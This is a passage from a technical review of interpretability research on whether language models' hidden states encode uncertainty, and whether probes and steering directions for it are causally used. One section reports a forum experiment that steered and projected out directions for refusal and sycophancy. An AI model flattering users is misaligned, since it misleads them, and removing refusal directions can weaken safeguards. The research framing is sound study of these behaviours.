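In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used output uncertainty as the training target for a probe. For each question, they sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it "high" or "low". They then trained a logistic regression to predict this label from a single hidden state, either at the last token of the question or at the end of one answer. The probe is meant to estimate semantic entropy from one pass instead of ten samples, not to add to it, and its training needs no reference answers.

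The probes predicted the label with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and data set, and did only slightly worse when they read the question alone. Part of this performance came from the type of question. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, probes on Llama-2-7B scored very high even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the yes/no questions, which usually have low semantic entropy because their answers have so few possible meanings. A probe can therefore do well by recognising a yes/no question.

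To check for such shortcuts, they added a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predicted chance of high entropy also fell. This result is encouraging because the probe had not seen passages in training. But the passage also changes the prompt's length and format. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would test whether the probe responds to the answer or only to the presence of a passage.

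Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as correctness probes on familiar data. On data sets not used in training, they did better by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points, depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes learn cues specific to one data set, such as a subject the model finds hard, while semantic entropy is a property of the model itself. The semantic entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from samples. Replacing sampling with Ji and colleagues' later probes for semantic and verbal uncertainty also lowered accuracy on two of three data sets.

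Even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss errors like "Sydney", which the model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues' network, trained on correctness labels, detected such errors fairly well. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore combines an entropy score and a correctness probe's prediction in a logistic regression with no other inputs.

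## Whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

Even if a probe provides information beyond the output probabilities, it may detect a signal that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. Three claims about a probe's direction are easy to confuse, and each needs its own test. In the table, w is the probe's weight vector, v is w scaled to length 1, and α is the steering strength.

| Claim | Test | Evidence for the claim |
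|---|---|---|
| The information is readable | Score held-out examples with w·h | The probe beats the baselines |
| Adding the direction changes behaviour | Replace h with h + αv while the model runs | Behaviour changes more than with random vectors of the same length |
| Removing the direction abolishes the behaviour | Replace h with h − (h·v)v while the model runs | The behaviour disappears, but survives the removal of random directions |

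The removal test comes from *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which erased a property from the hidden states and measured the effect on the model's main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further step in which researchers explicitly put the property back and check that performance recovers. If behaviour doesn't change after removal, the model may still use the information. It may hold a second copy or take another route to the same output, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out.

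The earlier toy example shows the limits of the last two tests. It has 100 uncertain and 100 certain answers, and the difference between their means is (1, 1.8), where the first entry is uncertainty and the second is style. Suppose two models decide whether to withhold each answer. One withholds it if the uncertainty entry is above 0.5, and the other if the style entry is above 1.5.

| Answers withheld, out of 200 | Model that uses uncertainty | Model that uses style |
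|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 | 100 |
| Difference of means added | 200 | 200 |
| Difference of means projected out | 20 | 0 |

Adding the direction has the same effect on both models. Removing it works better on the model that does not use uncertainty, because the direction mostly represents style. So a direction can pass all three tests without representing uncertainty, and the controls for surface features are still needed alongside causal tests.

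### Signals that are readable but may have no effect

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped hidden states at layer 21 of an 80-layer model by the entropy of the next-token probabilities and averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the states clearly encoded entropy. But steering the hidden states towards any point on that curve changed the output entropy only marginally. The output entropy did change when they steered along a different signal, which represented how low a probability the model had assigned to the latest input token. A probe for output entropy could therefore score very well at that layer without finding anything that controls entropy.

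An experiment posted on a forum in 2026, without peer review, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar gap between answerability and abstention on the 3,369 questions in SelfAware. By layer 15, a linear probe identified unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 97.4%. The model abstained on only 24% of those questions, and on 27% of the answerable ones.

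The author also projected each question onto the difference of means, where lower values mean "unanswerable":

| Question | Model's reply | Number | Average projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Abstained | 641 | +1.56 |
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

The unanswerable questions the model answered lie slightly further from the answerable ones than the unanswerable questions it declined. If the model abstained when this signal was strong, they would lie closer. The author takes this as a sign that the model represents answerability but does not act on it.

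SelfAware is a poor data set for that conclusion, because the direction may only separate forum questions from quiz questions. The most forum-like questions may ask for opinions, which chat models readily give. The abstentions on answerable questions may also be sensible, since many of those questions are trivia that a small model can't answer. The author neither added nor removed the direction, so the study doesn't test whether the model uses it.

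### Why steering is a weak control for style

Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but not that it represents uncertainty. If a direction represents only hedging, adding it will still produce hedged answers, as adding Ji and colleagues' direction does. The same problem arises when researchers choose a direction for its ability to make a model abstain, as Lavi and colleagues did.

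The spread of sampled answers is more informative. A researcher can steer the model on a question it always answers correctly, sample many replies, remove the hedges and compute the semantic entropy of the remaining answers. Suppose the correct answer is Tokyo. If the direction controls only tone, every reply will still name Tokyo, perhaps as "possibly Tokyo". If it controls the model's uncertainty about the answer, some replies should name other cities. This test also needs the comparison with random vectors.

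If the spread does not change, the direction may still carry information about uncertainty. Once the model has settled on an answer, it might use a summary held in this direction to decide whether to hedge or abstain.

Abstention is another possible measure, since steering along a direction that represents uncertainty might increase abstention on unknown questions but not on known ones. However, abstention rates can mislead. Suppose the log-odds of abstaining are −1 on unknown questions and −6 on known ones, and steering adds 3 to both by making "I don't know" more likely. Abstention rises from 27% to 88% on unknown questions, but only from 0.2% to 5% on known ones. The effect looks selective even though the log-odds rose equally for both. Researchers should therefore compare changes in log-odds, or choose known and unknown questions on which the model is equally likely to abstain before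 steering.

### Steering a decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered abstention in Gemma 3 27B. They gave it factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option for abstaining. To build the direction, they used questions the model had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each:

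margin = highest probability among options 1 to 4 − probability of option 5

In one experiment, the steering direction was the average hidden state of 25 high-margin questions minus that of 25 low-margin ones. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 other questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, it abstained on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

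Kumaran and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible pathways. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between abstaining and the real options, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. They concluded that confidence drives abstention.

The analysis can't rule out a direct push towards option 5, the option to abstain. The model always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 had the highest probability. The shift in confidence is therefore almost a continuous measure of the decision itself. The margin used to build the direction also includes the probability of option 5.

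The probabilities of the four real options could show whether steering makes the model less sure which answer is right or only pushes it directly toward abstaining. Suppose they are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with 0.2 for abstaining. A direct push that raises abstention to 0.6 halves the others to 0.25, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The most likely option's share of the probability not given to abstention stays at 62.5%. If steering made the model less sure which answer was right, that share would fall.

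*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives another reason not to treat abstention as a measure of uncertainty about correctness. In the experiments mentioned earlier, models answered first and later chose whether to abstain. Linear probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstention, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but correctness with only about 0.66. At the layer where the decision was easiest to predict, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles (cosine −0.01).

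Kumaran also built one steering direction from the model's stated confidence and another from its option probabilities, then removed from each the part it shared with the other. Pushing the model towards low confidence along the rest of the stated-confidence direction still increased abstention. This remainder may have little to do with correctness, which would mean that a direction can control abstention without helping to identify wrong answers. Across eight combinations of model and data set, the part of stated confidence that option probabilities did not explain predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, and correctness with 0.49, which is about chance.

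### How easily steering changes an answer

Uncertainty may also affect how well steering works. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B as it reasoned step by step. At each token, they sampled alternative continuations to estimate how likely the model was to reach each final answer.

In Zur and colleagues' main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The right answer is a 3% profit, but the model concludes there is a 3% loss. To steer it towards the right answer, they took the average hidden state of 500 responses that reached that answer and subtracted the average of 500 that did not. They added this vector from a chosen token onwards and sampled ten continuations. Steering success was the share that reached the right answer, minus the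 share expected without steering.

Steering success was fairly high until token 114, where the model wrote "loss", and then dropped almost to zero. Across token positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the right answer before steering, both on a logarithmic scale. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is unsure of its final answer.

The correlation uses the probability of one answer, which is slightly different from uncertainty. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would be nearly certain, and steering could add almost nothing. The drop at token 114 may also come from the text, since steering does not erase the word "loss" and later tokens have to follow on from it. The vector separates one answer from the others, so it is not an uncertainty direction.

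A second experiment used linear probes to predict the probabilities of Llama's final answers, either from Llama's own hidden states or from those of Gemma 2 2B reading the same text. At layer 8, the error (the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction) was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, averaged over ten problems. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the information the probe used was therefore available from the text.

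The remaining gap may reflect information specific to Llama, but Gemma is also smaller and may extract less from the same text. Zur and colleagues held out individual tokens rather than whole problems, and neighbouring tokens usually have similar answer probabilities. Both probes could therefore do well by matching a test token to nearby training tokens from the same response.

### Removing a direction

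Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested both adding a direction and removing it. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma 2 that were active mainly on names the model could recall facts about, or mainly on names it couldn't. On 100 questions about unknown players, films, cities and songs, adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every time. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write along that direction greatly reduced its refusals. For comparison, they also steered the model with ten random features.

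Steering with the "unknown" direction also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the model, which normally helps retrieve facts associated with that name. This is evidence that the direction does more than select refusal words. It may still represent something narrower than uncertainty, because a model can recognise a famous player without knowing when he was born. The steering was also strong, at about twice the length of the hidden state, and its effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

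Another forum experiment from 2026, also not peer reviewed, found directions that could detect and steer refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but not silence them. In this experiment, silencing a behaviour meant reliably reducing its frequency by projecting out the direction, not necessarily eliminating it.

| Model and behaviour | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
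|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Silenced | Silenced |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Not silenced (rose by 3 points) | Silenced |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Silenced | Not silenced |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Not silenced | Not silenced at three of four checkpoints |

The Mistral difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.49, so it did not detect refusal, although the author writes that every direction did.

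The author attributes this to features such as sentence length or formality, which vary within each class and also differ between them. The difference of means then points partly along such a feature, and projecting out that difference removes the feature but leaves most of the signal the model uses. To correct for this, the author removed the direction along which examples of the same class varied most and recomputed the difference of means. In Gemma 2, projecting out the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

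That result supports the explanation, but the author did not measure sentence length or identify the feature. The explanation also doesn't cover sycophancy in Llama 3, where the difference of means worked and logistic regression failed. Projecting out a difference of means always equalizes the two classes' average hidden states at the place where the researcher computed them. If the behaviour survives on similar prompts, the model may be using other tokens, or later layers may be restoring the signal.

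### Removing whole layers

Teplica and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that produce its answer also determine the output of a "do I know this" probe. In eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, they changed parts of the model rather than the probe's direction.

They used causal tracing, running each question three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they replaced the embeddings of the subject's name with zeros, so the model could not tell whom or what the question was about. The third was the same as the second, except that they restored the original hidden state at one token and layer. For each location, they recorded how much this recovered the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output. If both depend on the same components, restoring a given location should recover them by the same proportion.

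This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases. It did better than chance, at the 5% level, in 403 of 414 tests on individual questions. There were exceptions when the answer appeared in the question. When one model was asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the "Google" token made it less likely to answer "Google" but raised the probe's confidence.

Teplica and colleagues also set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time to zero, and predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed. The fit was looser, with a median R² of 0.33 (1 is a perfect fit), but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and data set. Larger models can often compensate for one missing layer, so they also switched off random sets of layers. The layers that mattered most for accuracy again tended to matter most for the probe.

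Some researchers conclude that a model's confidence comes mainly from the process that produces its answer, not from a separate assessment. But they acknowledge that some layers matter for almost everything a model does, and that removing one can damage its ability to write coherent text. Removing the same layers might also affect a probe for an unrelated property, so testing such a probe would be a useful control.

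The probe also reads the last layer, from which the model computes its output probabilities. When the model was confidently wrong, the probe sometimes seemed to follow the wrong answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The probe may therefore measure how much probability the model gives an answer. That probability would depend on the same components whether or not the model uses the probe's direction for anything else. To test whether it does, Teplica and colleagues would have to remove the direction itself and leave the layers intact.
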